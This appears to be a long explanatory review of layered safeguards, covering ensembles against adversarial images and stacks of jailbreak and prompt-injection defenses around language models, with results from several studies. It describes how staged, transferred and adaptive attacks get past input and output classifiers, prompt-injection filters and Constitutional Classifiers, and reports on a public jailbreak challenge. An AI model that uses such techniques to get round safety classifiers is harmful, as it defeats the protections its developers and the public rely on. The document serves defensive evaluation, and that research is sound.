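Tramèr's team found a similar limit to Mixup Inference, a defense that blends the image with several others and averages the network's predictions. Its designers applied it to an adversarially trained network whose accuracy under attack was 42.5% without it, and reported about 57% with it. A better attack reduced this to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network alone. ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, did worse. Combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from 50% to 32% once the attack averaged over the random deletions, while adversarial training alone gives the same type of network over 40%. Here, too, the designers had trained the network against an attack that was too weak.

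A little arithmetic shows why the members' own robustness matters so much. If three members vote and at least two are robust on an image against every allowed alteration, the attacker can't win on that image, however well he knows the system. Suppose each member is robust on 40% of images:

- If all three are robust on the same images, the vote is guaranteed on 40%, no better than one member.
- If their robust images overlap only by chance, the guarantee covers 35%, which is slightly worse.
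- If every image that any member handles robustly is covered by exactly two of them, the guarantee reaches 60%.

If the images on which each member is robust overlap by chance, the vote is more robust than a single member only when each member is robust on more than half of the images. For example, if each is robust on 60%, the vote is guaranteed to be correct on about 65%.

If all the members are broken, the guarantee covers no images. The defense then works only if no single alteration fools two members in the same way, an assumption that failed for EMPIR and the other ensembles. Combining robust and broken members can be worse than using a robust one alone. With one member robust on 40% of images and two robust on none, the guarantee drops from 40% to zero, because the two broken members can outvote the robust one.

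Combining several robust classifiers therefore helps only if they are robust on different images. But Wang and her colleagues found that attacks also transfer between adversarially trained classifiers, and that two robust networks with different architectures can share more weaknesses than a robust network and an ordinary one with the same architecture.

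## Whether language-model safeguards fail on the same inputs

Stacking safeguards around a language model works well if they miss different attacks. The usual advice assumes they do, but Alotaibi and Ahmed found no study that had measured whether this is true for any pair of safeguards. So they put seven safeguards around a language model and attacked them individually, in pairs and all together.

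### Seven layers around two small models

The seven safeguards work in quite different ways:

- A likelihood filter blocks prompts with a stretch of text that the language model rates as very improbable, such as a string of random characters.
- A token-anomaly check looks for odd text with simple statistics and no neural network.
- The guard model is a separate network of 8 billion parameters, trained to classify requests and answers by a safety policy.
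- Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the language model's internal activations, one at an early stage of its processing and one about halfway through.
- A refusal prompt is a fixed instruction that makes the model readier to refuse.
- A perturbation vote makes four copies of the prompt with a tenth of the characters swapped, generates an answer to each, and returns one from the majority, whether most of the answers refuse or comply.

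Alotaibi and Ahmed set the filter, the anomaly check and the probes to block about 1% of a separate collection of ordinary instructions. They chose Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model that rarely refuses, as their main target because they could not measure how often layers fail together if the layers hardly ever failed. They then repeated the work on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses much more often. The attacker tried to get answers to the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test set.

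The main attack was a genetic search. It put sentences from a pool of 30 in front of the request, kept the combinations that made the model most likely to start its answer by agreeing, and recombined them for 30 generations. In the second attack, another language model read the target's reply and rewrote its own prompt. Both attacks were adaptive because they adjusted to the layer they faced. The genetic search tried a median of 720 prompts per request, and the rewriting attack tried 24. Each attack ran three times with different random seeds, and an automated grader decided which answers were harmful.

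### Three ways to fail together

Suppose a model has two safeguards, a filter that blocks garbled text and a classifier that blocks prompts with a recognizably harmful meaning. A tester tries ten harmful requests against each safeguard separately. To get past the filter, he puts each request into a fluent story, and eight are answered. To get past the classifier, he scrambles the spelling, and the same eight are answered. Measured by which requests can get past each safeguard, the two fail together completely.

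The classifier would have blocked every story, and the filter would have blocked every scrambled prompt, so no prompt would have passed both layers. The formula for joint misses needs this measure of how often both layers miss the same prompt.

The tester then attacks both layers together and finds a fluent euphemism that passes both for five of the ten requests. He could not have predicted that number from the earlier results. The separate attacks suggested eight and the shared prompts suggested none, because he had not yet looked for a prompt that would pass both layers. With a different pair of layers, he might have found no such prompt.

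### Which layer matters depends on the attack

The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer. The fixed suffix is a static attack that adds the same precomputed string to every request.

| Layer in place | Genetic search | Rewriting attack | Fixed suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Refusal prompt | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
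| Early probe | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Token-anomaly check | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Middle probe | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Perturbation vote | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the genetic search. The perturbation vote helped a little, and the other five layers made no measurable difference. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt with the fixed suffix but none of the fluent prompts.

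The rewriting attack got past the guard model in 19% of attempts, over six times as often as the genetic search, with a thirtieth of the tries. Alotaibi and Ahmed explain that the genetic search assembles stock sentences that a guard model detects as a jailbreak, while the rewriting attack rewords the request so that it looks harmless. They credit the guard with stopping 81% of the rewriting attempts, but 78% failed with no safeguard at all, so the guard only lowered the attack's success from 22% to 19%. The refusal prompt, which did not help against the genetic search, lowered it to 7%.

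These comparisons slightly understate the layers' strength, because the attacks on a defended model started from prompts already found against the bare model and then searched further. Even so, a tester who ran only the genetic search would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt, while one who ran only the rewriting attack might have done the reverse.

### The same requests get past different layers

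The six layers other than the guard model form 15 pairs. Under the genetic search, the requests that got past one layer of a pair were largely the same ones that got past the other, with an average φ of 0.585. By itself, this would look like strong evidence that the layers share weaknesses.

To check, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared the runs. The average φ was 0.620, so two separate attacks on the bare model agree about as well as attacks on two different safeguards. Five of the 15 pairs of safeguards had a higher φ, by at most 0.026, but the three comparisons behind the average ranged from 0.564 to 0.658, so no pair was clearly above it.

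Most of the overlap arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever layer is in place. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for independently written programs. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded against the bare model, the average φ fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. By a second statistical method, difficulty accounted for 83% of the association. The results were similar for the rewriting attack, with no pair clearly above the level for the bare model, though difficulty explained only 48% of the association for that attack.

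This comparison had little chance of detecting shared weaknesses, however. Separate runs of the genetic search against the same layer agreed with a φ of only 0.42 to 0.65, depending on the layer. Two layers with identical weaknesses would therefore have scored about the same as the bare model did against itself. Most of the six layers also did not slow the attack, so comparing two of them is close to comparing two runs with no safeguard. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude only that the layers are not independent, and that the experiment cannot show whether the way the layers work is the reason.

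The pairs that include the guard model have a φ between 0.01 and 0.11, but φ can be this low even when one layer fails on nearly all the requests that the other misses. When one layer fails on 3% of requests and the other on 72%, φ cannot go above about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that maximum. Nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter, so adding the filter blocked almost no further requests.

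On Llama-2, the attack on the bare model succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests. With so few successes, the three comparisons between runs gave φ values of 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, which vary too much to serve as a baseline. Difficulty accounted for 34% of the association. The method therefore works best on weak defenses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed say they have not solved the problem of measuring joint failure among strong ones.

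### Layers that changed nothing

For the second measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed took 800 finished prompts from their genetic searches and gave all of them to each layer and to the bare model. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the prompts, so both passed on Vicuna's own answers. Each therefore had a φ of 1.000 with the other and with the bare model. The value between the two layers is not evidence that they share every weakness. The anomaly check blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard model 786.

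A tester who left out the bare model would have reported a strong correlation between the two safeguards, even though neither had any effect on this attack at this setting. Testing the bare model on the same prompts takes little effort, and Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend it for every such comparison.

The number of prompts a safeguard blocks can overstate how much protection it adds. On Llama-2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but nearly the same prompts produced harmful answers with it as without it (φ = 0.965), because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The anomaly check blocked only 295 prompts but stopped many more that would have worked than the probe did.

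The middle probe also shows how a good detector can become useless under attack. It scores a random harmful prompt from the benchmark above a random harmless one 93% of the time (an AUROC of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing). On Vicuna, it blocked 89 of the 100 plain harmful requests. The genetic search then pushed the scores down into the range of harmless prompts, and the probe blocked none of the 300 attacked requests. The highest score among them was −10.5, well below the threshold of −5.2.

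The early probe was poor at detecting harmful prompts to begin with. It separated two collections of harmless prompts better (0.866) than it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones (0.643), so it had mostly learned to recognize a prompt's source or topic.

### Attacking the assembled stack

For the third measure, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole stacks and compared the results with an estimate that a developer could make by attacking each layer separately. The estimate counts the requests that got past every layer in those separate attacks.

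| Stack on Vicuna | Measured attack success | Estimate from separate attacks | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven layers | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Six layers, no guard model | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Likelihood filter and anomaly check | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Both probes | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Middle probe and refusal prompt | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Anomaly check and perturbation vote | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

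The estimate of attack success was too low for all five stacks without the guard model. With the guard model, attacks succeeded too rarely for the comparison to be informative. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six-layer stack did better than its strongest layer, reducing attack success from 65% to 57%, but this was less than half the estimated reduction.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interaction between layers, but chance explains it about as well for the pairs. The genetic search is random, so it can fail on a request in one run and succeed in another, and the estimate counts a request only if every separate run succeeded. Applying the same estimate to two runs on the bare model gives about 0.67 instead of 0.74. That gap of 0.07 arises without any layers to interact, and the gaps for the four pairs were 0.07 to 0.09. The practical warning still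 holds, because a developer who calculates protection this way will overstate it whatever the cause.

Interaction between layers is much clearer for false refusals, which involve no random search. Of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, Vicuna alone refused 8, and adding the guard model raised that to 26. Tested one at a time, the seven layers refused 60 of the prompts between them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused on its own. The refusal prompt and the perturbation vote both change what the model generates, and together they produced refusals that neither caused separately. The stack also refused 398 of 400 other harmless prompts, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

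Adding the other six layers to the guard model did not measurably reduce attack success (3% to 2%) and more than tripled false refusals. On Llama-2, the full stack blocked all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt in both sets. Llama-2 already refused half of the first set without any safeguards. A six-layer stack without the guard model had an attack success rate of 6.3% on Llama-2, compared with an estimated 1.3% for the stack and 5.3% for its best single layer.

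### What the authors had to correct

An earlier version of the paper described safeguards that "fail on the same inputs", although each safeguard had faced different prompts. It had measured whether the same requests could get past each layer, not whether the same prompts could. The experiment also reused the same random numbers for different layers, so if neither of two layers affected the attack, the search ran identically against both and the results matched for a reason unrelated to the safeguards. The current version separates the two measures and gives every search its own random numbers.

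After two runs on Llama-2, the baseline φ was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the result on Vicuna. A third run lowered the average baseline to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded it, so Alotaibi and Ahmed withdrew the conclusion.

The hypothesis that the shared language model makes the safeguards fail together remains open. To test it, someone would have to change the model while keeping the safeguards fixed, for instance by training it to refuse more reliably, and see whether the safeguards' failures become less correlated.

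The grading was also noisy. The automated grader sometimes gave different verdicts on the same answer, and it declined to judge 240 answers, most of them harmful. One of the two authors read 618 answers, mainly the difficult ones, and labeled more of them harmful than the automated graders had. With that author's labels, no pair without the guard model exceeded the baseline, so the main comparison does not depend on the automated grader.

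These results may not generalize. The tests used two small models from 2023 and one set of safeguards, several of which had no effect at the chosen thresholds. They covered single prompts, not long conversations or instructions hidden in documents. A stack of several strong classifiers could behave quite differently.

### Guardrail ensembles that report gains

Others have tested such stacks, and most report that combining defenses helps. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared 15 defenses and many combinations of them. The strongest stack it recommends uses two classifiers on the request, a modified prompt and three classifiers on the answer. On Vicuna and GPT-3.5, this stack cut the success of five attacks by an average of 97.4%, compared with 79.9% for the best single input classifier. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 9% on an automated measure.

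The combined effect of the layers in this test was fairly close to the product of their separate effects. One pair of input classifiers cut attack success to 17.7% of its original level, and one pair of output classifiers cut it to 16.3%. Multiplying those shares gives 2.9% for all four classifiers together, compared with the 5.4% measured. The comparison is rough because the percentages are averages over different attacks and models, but combining the layers clearly helped. The benefit also held on newer models. On GPT-5.4-mini, the strongest stack stopped all the attacks that had succeeded, but it also refused 7.6% of a set of harmless but sensitive-looking prompts, none of which the bare model had refused.

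However, Luo and Han chose the five attacks because they succeeded against undefended models, and they acknowledge that this may leave out attacks aimed at particular defenses. Their 97.4% figure therefore applies to an attacker who has not prepared for the stack.

More layers do not always help, even against attackers like that. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, combined language models that each judge whether a prompt is an attack. They tested these combinations on real harmless messages to Singapore's public-service chatbots and on attacks that an automated method had developed against those chatbots, not against the judges. A weighted average of two judges sometimes did modestly better than one, but adding more judges often made performance worse.

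Combinations seem more promising when the layers draw on different information. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic found that a probe and a separately trained classifier did better together than either did alone on a fixed set of jailbreaks. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which tested no adaptive attacker, Yang found that a fixed-rule layer and a model judge missed the same inputs about as often as they would if their errors were independent. Two model judges did so far more often. But different methods can still struggle with the same kind of attack. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) mapped the errors of several prompt-injection detectors on 450 samples. Each detector had its own pattern of errors, but the misses were most concentrated in one category of well-hidden attacks.

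Some studies include an attacker who adapts, but only to part of the stack. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the attacker kept 20 malicious prompts under 100 tokens, too short for one detector to analyze. That detector caught none of them, but the full set of 34 detectors caught all 20, and still caught 14 with its main semantic classifier switched off. The other 33 detectors made up for the one that failed, as stacking is meant to allow, but the attacker had not tried to evade them. The system caught only 22 of 30 attacks that were reworded and placed in long business documents.

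An attacker who targets the remaining detectors may find each of them easy to beat. Nasr and colleagues ran their adaptive search against four prompt-injection detectors, one at a time, using each detector's confidence score as feedback. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three. One of the three was PromptGuard, a small classifier in every stack Luo and Han recommend. Other layers in those stacks might have caught the same prompts, so the result does not show that the stacks would fail.

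Huang, Xiu and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether safeguards fail on the same inputs in *DualBreach*. They built an ensemble, EGuard, by training a set of decision trees to combine the verdicts of five guardrails. They then compared it with Llama Guard 3 alone, the strongest of the five on average, on three sets of harmful requests. Against older attacks that take little account of guardrails, EGuard sometimes did much better. On one set, it let through 9% of prompts from one attack, compared with 36% for Llama Guard 3, and 30% from another, compared with 55%.

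Their own attack rewrites a request to look harmless, then optimizes it against both a guardrail and a language model. The ensemble reduced the share of these prompts getting through only from 97% to 90% on one set and from 87% to 74% on another, and the share stayed at 100% on the third. The attack used Llama Guard 3 as its guardrail, so nearly all of these prompts got past the ensemble without being optimized against it.

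## Attacks on whole language-model safeguard pipelines

The closest language-model counterpart to the 2017 attacks on combined image defenses is the STACK study by McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. They built a pipeline from openly available models, checked that it stopped ordinary jailbreaks, and then attacked it one layer at a time.

### What the pipeline stops

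The pipeline puts an input classifier and an output classifier around Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The team required each classifier to be smaller than Qwen3-14B, because developers want these checks to be fast and cheap. They tried six classifiers, using the same one in both positions. Four were ready-made safety models. The other two, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2, were general chat models prompted with a couple of worked examples to judge whether a text was dangerous.

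The main test set was ClearHarm, a collection of requests for help in causing harm with weapons. It excludes requests with an innocent use, so a model can't comply without giving dangerous information. This makes harmful answers easier for the classifiers to detect, since rewording such a request does little to make the answer look harmless. The table gives the share of requests for which each of three static attacks got a harmful answer.

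| Classifier in both positions | Persuasive rewording | Rewriting inside another task | Random changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% | 62% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 28% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 42% | 3% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 100% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B with instructions | 1% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 with instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All six pipelines have the same three layers, but their results range from nearly useless to perfect. Gemma 2 did better than ShieldGemma, even though Google trained ShieldGemma from the same base model specifically for safety classification. On StrongREJECT, a broader set of 313 harmful requests, persuasive rewording still succeeded against the Gemma 2 pipeline 12% of the time. Many of those requests also have legitimate uses, and McKenzie and colleagues suspect the attack exploits this to make both the request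 and the answer look ethical.

The two classifiers contributed about equally to the 15% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier. That rate may favor the defender less than it seems. Part of the test set consists of harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake, so at the same settings the classifiers would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic. The settings were still strict, since on a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma 2 blocked any request it scored above 0.047 for harm and any answer it scored above 0.011.

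### Beating the layers one at a time

None of the three ordinary attacks was designed for a pipeline. Persuasive rewording gets Qwen3-14B to answer, but the input classifier still flags the request as dangerous, and the output classifier flags the answer. The staged attack of McKenzie and colleagues keeps the rewording and adds a separate part to get past each classifier.

The attacker in this experiment learns only whether an attempt got through and, if it didn't, which layer stopped it. He sees no scores or model internals. He can still revise his requests until the input classifier lets them pass, keep what worked, and move on to the output classifier. He has to work in this order because he learns nothing about the later layers from a request that the input classifier blocks. The output classifier is also harder to reach, since he can influence it only through the model's answer. Finally,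 he combines the parts into a single request.

The parts of the attack aimed at the classifiers work for many requests. The team developed them on StrongREJECT and reused them on ClearHarm. An attacker therefore does the demanding work once and needs only a few rewordings for each further request.

With up to 40 rewordings per request, the best version of the staged attack got maximally harmful answers to 71% of the ClearHarm requests, compared with 0% for the best ordinary attack. In the one example for which the team published scores, rewording alone left the request at 0.9998 and the answer at 0.996. The staged attack lowered these scores to 0.014 and 0.002, less than a third of one threshold and less than a fifth of the other, so slightly stricter thresholds would not have stopped it.

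The search took 507 hours on H100 processors, which cost about $1,000 to rent. The input classifier took 71 of those hours and the output classifier took 436, since the model has to write an answer for every trial at that stage. As the theory of staged search predicts, the computing times of the two stages added up instead of multiplying. An attacker who faced only the input classifier would have spent about $140. The second classifier helps by raising that price, but neither amount would stop a determined group. The total leaves out the considerable computing time the team used to find settings that worked, and the expertise needed to find them may well be scarcer than the money.

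Results varied from run to run. The team made 20 runs against the input classifier and kept three of the results, then made 60 runs against the output classifier and picked four complete attacks to test. The 71% success rate comes from the best of those four. The others did worse, even though each of their parts had worked on its own layer. Taking the best of four is fair in a security test, since a real attacker would do the same, but it does not show what a typical run achieves. When the team repeated the experiment on StrongREJECT and with three other models in place of Qwen3-14B, the success rate exceeded 30% in every case.

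### Preparing the attack on a substitute

A developer could hide which layer refused a request, so McKenzie and colleagues also tried an attack that doesn't need this information. They built a substitute pipeline whose classifiers they could inspect freely, developed the parts of the attack on it, and then used them against the Gemma 2 pipeline. The substitute's classifiers ran on Qwen3, a different family of models, and had much simpler instructions. Even so, the transferred attack succeeded on 33% of the ClearHarm requests. It took only 15 hours of computing, or about $30, because full access to the classifiers' scores makes the search far more efficient.

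The abstract slightly overstates this result by presenting it as evidence for attacks "with no access to the target pipeline". To save time, the team chose the best candidates by testing them against the target's separate components. An outsider couldn't do that and would have to try pairs of candidates on the complete pipeline. That seems feasible with ten runs' worth of candidates for each classifier, but nobody measured how many attempts it would take or how well the chosen pair would work.

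The transferred attack is also much harder to notice. At the settings the team reports, one run of the step-by-step search against the input classifier would submit roughly 260,000 harmful requests, and the team made 20 runs. An operator watching for this could hardly miss it. The transferred attack sends at most 40 versions of each request once the attacker has chosen its parts. The 71% result therefore applies to an operator who ignores a huge number of blocked requests, and the 33% result to an attacker who has some help in choosing candidates.

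### What the layers still cost the attacker

The staged attack reached 71% against the full pipeline, while plain rewording reached 99% against the bare model. Most of this gap came from the attack itself rather than the classifiers, since the best version of the attack did nearly as well with the classifiers in place as without them. The parts of the attack that got past the classifiers interfered with Qwen3-14B's responses, making them less helpful or off topic. McKenzie and colleagues had optimized each part almost independently, and they expect an attack that accounts for this interference to do better.

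Every disguise added to a jailbreak makes a useful answer less likely, which helps protect the pipeline. Someone attacking an image classifier doesn't have this problem, because they can change the picture in any way that keeps the distortion small.

The output classifier in these experiments read complete answers. Many developers prefer to check answers as the model writes them, so that users don't have to wait. A classifier used this way would have stopped the transferred attack, because the harmful content came before the text meant to fool the classifier. The team tried putting that text first but could not get the attack to transfer. But with this kind of checking, the user may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it, and could piece together a longer one from several attempts.

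Adding a second classifier also stops attacks designed to beat only one. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of PRP, an earlier attack that defeats output classifiers but relies on a suspicious request that an input classifier could easily block.

He et al. asked how much harder a combined image defense is to beat than its strongest component. STACK does not answer this question for its own pipeline, because the team never ran the staged attack on a pipeline with only one classifier. The compute figures hint at an answer, but they come without success rates. The pipeline was also less varied than it could have been, because one model served as both classifiers under different instructions. The team did use a modified version of the approach to find weaknesses in two commercial systems, so the approach isn't limited to pipelines of this kind.

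### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The STACK pipeline may have failed only because its classifiers were poor, and other defenses might work better as layers. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defenses. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Three of the twelve defenses change the prompt, for example by marking which text the model should trust. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters that look for malicious text. The last two rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the model still tries to take the same action, such as sending an email, the instruction must have come from a document it was reading, and MELON raises an alarm.

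The team searched for attacks in four ways: following gradients, training a language model by reinforcement learning to write them, running the evolutionary search described earlier, and asking people to find them. More than 500 people took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

All twelve defenses failed. Against the trained models, the attacks succeeded 96% to 100% of the time. One of these models was MetaSecAlign, whose designers had reported a 2% attack success rate. Attacks on RPO, a defense that adds an optimized instruction to the prompt, succeeded 98% of the time with reinforcement learning and 96% with gradients. Secrecy did little to protect MELON. On one model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defense and 95% with a description of it.

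The team published directly comparable results for seven of the defenses on AgentDojo's office tasks. The figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% |
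| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% |

The four filters behaved much as image detectors had. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but with it in place the model completed only about half as many tasks as before. PromptGuard, which interfered least with the model's tasks, hardly hindered the search for attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

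The adaptive search's success rate varied by model and defense. On GPT-5 Mini, it succeeded 75% of the time with no defense and 47% with Spotlighting. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, defended or not, so a static test would have shown no difference between the defenses. In one contest task with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against the undefended model and 0.4% against MELON. At least one person still beat every challenge, but a drop that large gives a defender many more failed attempts to notice.

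The team also left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. In most of the chosen tasks, an attack on such a system would fail because nothing in the text can change the plan. These systems can handle only some kinds of work, but the failure of the twelve defenses doesn't show that they would fail too.

### When two of the twelve work together

None of the twelve defenses was a stack of separate defenses, and Nasr and colleagues say they tested each one in isolation. They do write that adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem and that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, but they give no success rate for any stack of detectors.

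Their detailed results include seven pairs of defenses. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its designers trained to resist prompt injection, and the team ran the other AgentDojo defenses on both MetaSecAlign and the original Llama model. Comparing the two models shows the effect of combining a trained defense with an external one.

| External defense | Search success, ordinary Llama | Search success, MetaSecAlign | Median tries, ordinary Llama | Median tries, MetaSecAlign |
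|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 99% | 14 | 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% | 99% | 17 | 37 |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Protect AI | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| MELON | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |
| Model Armor | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |

MetaSecAlign alone allowed 96% of attacks and MELON alone allowed 95%. Together they allowed 84%, a modest improvement. No other pair improved on its stronger defense by more than one percentage point. Each figure comes from about 80 test cases, so differences of a few points are not meaningful.

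Combining the defenses did increase the number of tries the search needed. The median was 45 tries to beat PIGuard on ordinary Llama, 37 to beat MetaSecAlign alone and 93 to beat the two together. If the numbers had multiplied, the pair would have needed about 1,700 tries, and the success rate would have collapsed because the search stopped after 800. The success rate did not collapse, and the numbers roughly added up instead, as they did in STACK, even though this search worked on both defenses at once. These figures are rough because the medians count only successful searches and separate runs varied a lot, but needing 93 tries instead of 45 does little to hinder an automated attack.

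### Evading one detector while the others watch

*Beyond Pattern Matching*, a prompt-injection study first posted in April 2026, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Its author, Thamilvendhan Munirathinam, is an independent researcher who tested his own open-source tool, and he added the relevant experiments in July. He attacked two of the tool's detectors separately. One compares a prompt with known attacks, allowing for synonyms. It caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none of them after he replaced the telltale words with synonyms missing from its list. His 20 short prompts evaded the other detector, which looks for a sudden change in writing style.

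The complete tool of 34 detectors still blocked all 20 of those prompts, and it blocked 14 with its main classifier switched off. Munirathinam takes this as partial support for combining detectors that work in different ways.

But the short prompts still contained blunt instructions to override the model's orders, in the words that other detectors look for. The synonym detector flagged eight of them because nobody had chosen their wording to avoid it. Similarly, in the 2017 experiments, each of the other two detectors caught most images made to fool only Feinman's detector, but the attack on all three together succeeded every time.

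The result is also weaker evidence about combining defenses than the number of detectors suggests. The main classifier blocked all 20 attacks by itself, so the other 33 detectors added nothing on this set. They matter only if that classifier fails, and the experiment simulated a failure by switching it off while leaving the attacks unchanged. An attacker who had worked to get past the classifier would have submitted different text, and the remaining detectors might have caught more or less of it.

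The two evasions look easy to combine, since a prompt can be short and also avoid the listed words. The main classifier would then be the biggest obstacle. It is the same general type of model as three of the filters that the search by Nasr and colleagues defeated, though that doesn't prove it would be as easy to defeat. Munirathinam reports no results for prompts that combine the two evasions, or for running the synonym attacks through the complete tool, and says the full test, with attacks aimed at each layer in turn, is still to come.

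One optional part of his tool responds to an attacker's search for a working prompt rather than to the finished attack. It counts how often the same source submits prompts that score just below the alarm threshold, and lowers the threshold for that source if this keeps happening. In a trial, ten such prompts got through, and the tool then blocked an eleventh that scored lower than any of them. A prompt with the same score as the eleventh still passed when it came from another source. This could hinder someone who probes a live service from one account, but because the tool is open source, an attacker can do most of the probing on his own copy.

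## Red-teaming and real use of deployed layered safeguards

A company that sells access to a language model sees every prompt an attacker submits, including the failures. It can charge for prompts, limit their number and close the attacker's account. Most attackers in the experiments so far faced none of this, so layered safeguards might work better in production than in a laboratory. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company built mainly to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

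### Two classifiers and a list of rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, in which an input classifier checks the prompt and an output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it. After every token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. Claude's training to refuse harmful requests is a third layer.

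The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes examples of allowed and forbidden content. The developers translate and reword these examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks, then train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they change the rules and generate new examples.

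Anthropic meant each of the two classifiers to catch attacks that the other misses. An output classifier that can't see the prompt won't recognize a harmful answer written in a private code, so Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up such a code. This is closer to the favorable case in the theory than most layered defenses are, because the trick that defeats the output classifier has to appear in the prompt, which the input classifier checks.

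Anthropic's main concern was the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a given field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers in a row and can't tell which ones are wrong, so an occasional lapse by the model is of limited use.

To test the system, the developers invited 405 people to a bounty program run through HackerOne, a company that organizes rewards for finding security flaws. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. The developers estimate from usage logs that participants spent a total of 4,720 hours on the task, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, or more than six answered in similar detail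 to such a model.

One report looked like a winner at first, but the system had kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. Both classifiers had worked. The flaw was in the software that connected them to the user, so testing the classifiers separately would have missed it.

A bounty that nobody wins puts a limit on how easy a jailbreak is to find, but it can't show that none exists. If every hour of work had the same small chance of success, finding no jailbreaks in 4,720 hours would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours. At that rate, ten people working full time would find one in about a month, and a $15,000 prize would pay less than $10 an hour. The bounty therefore probably did not attract the kind of effort a well-funded attacker would make.

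The system that people attacked was also a prototype that refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests, this version refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. An unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement reports this result as attack success rates of 4.4% and 86% on 10,000 synthetic prompts. The developers had kept these attacks out of the training data, but nobody had optimized them against the finished classifiers, so the 95% figure measures protection against a static attacker.

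### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to jailbreak a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Participants had to get through eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. The challenge was planned for February 3 to 10 (The Decoder, 2025).

According to the unofficial summary, the system held for five days. By the end, 339 people had made over 300,000 attempts and four had passed all eight levels. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a true universal jailbreak. The successful techniques included ciphers and role-play.

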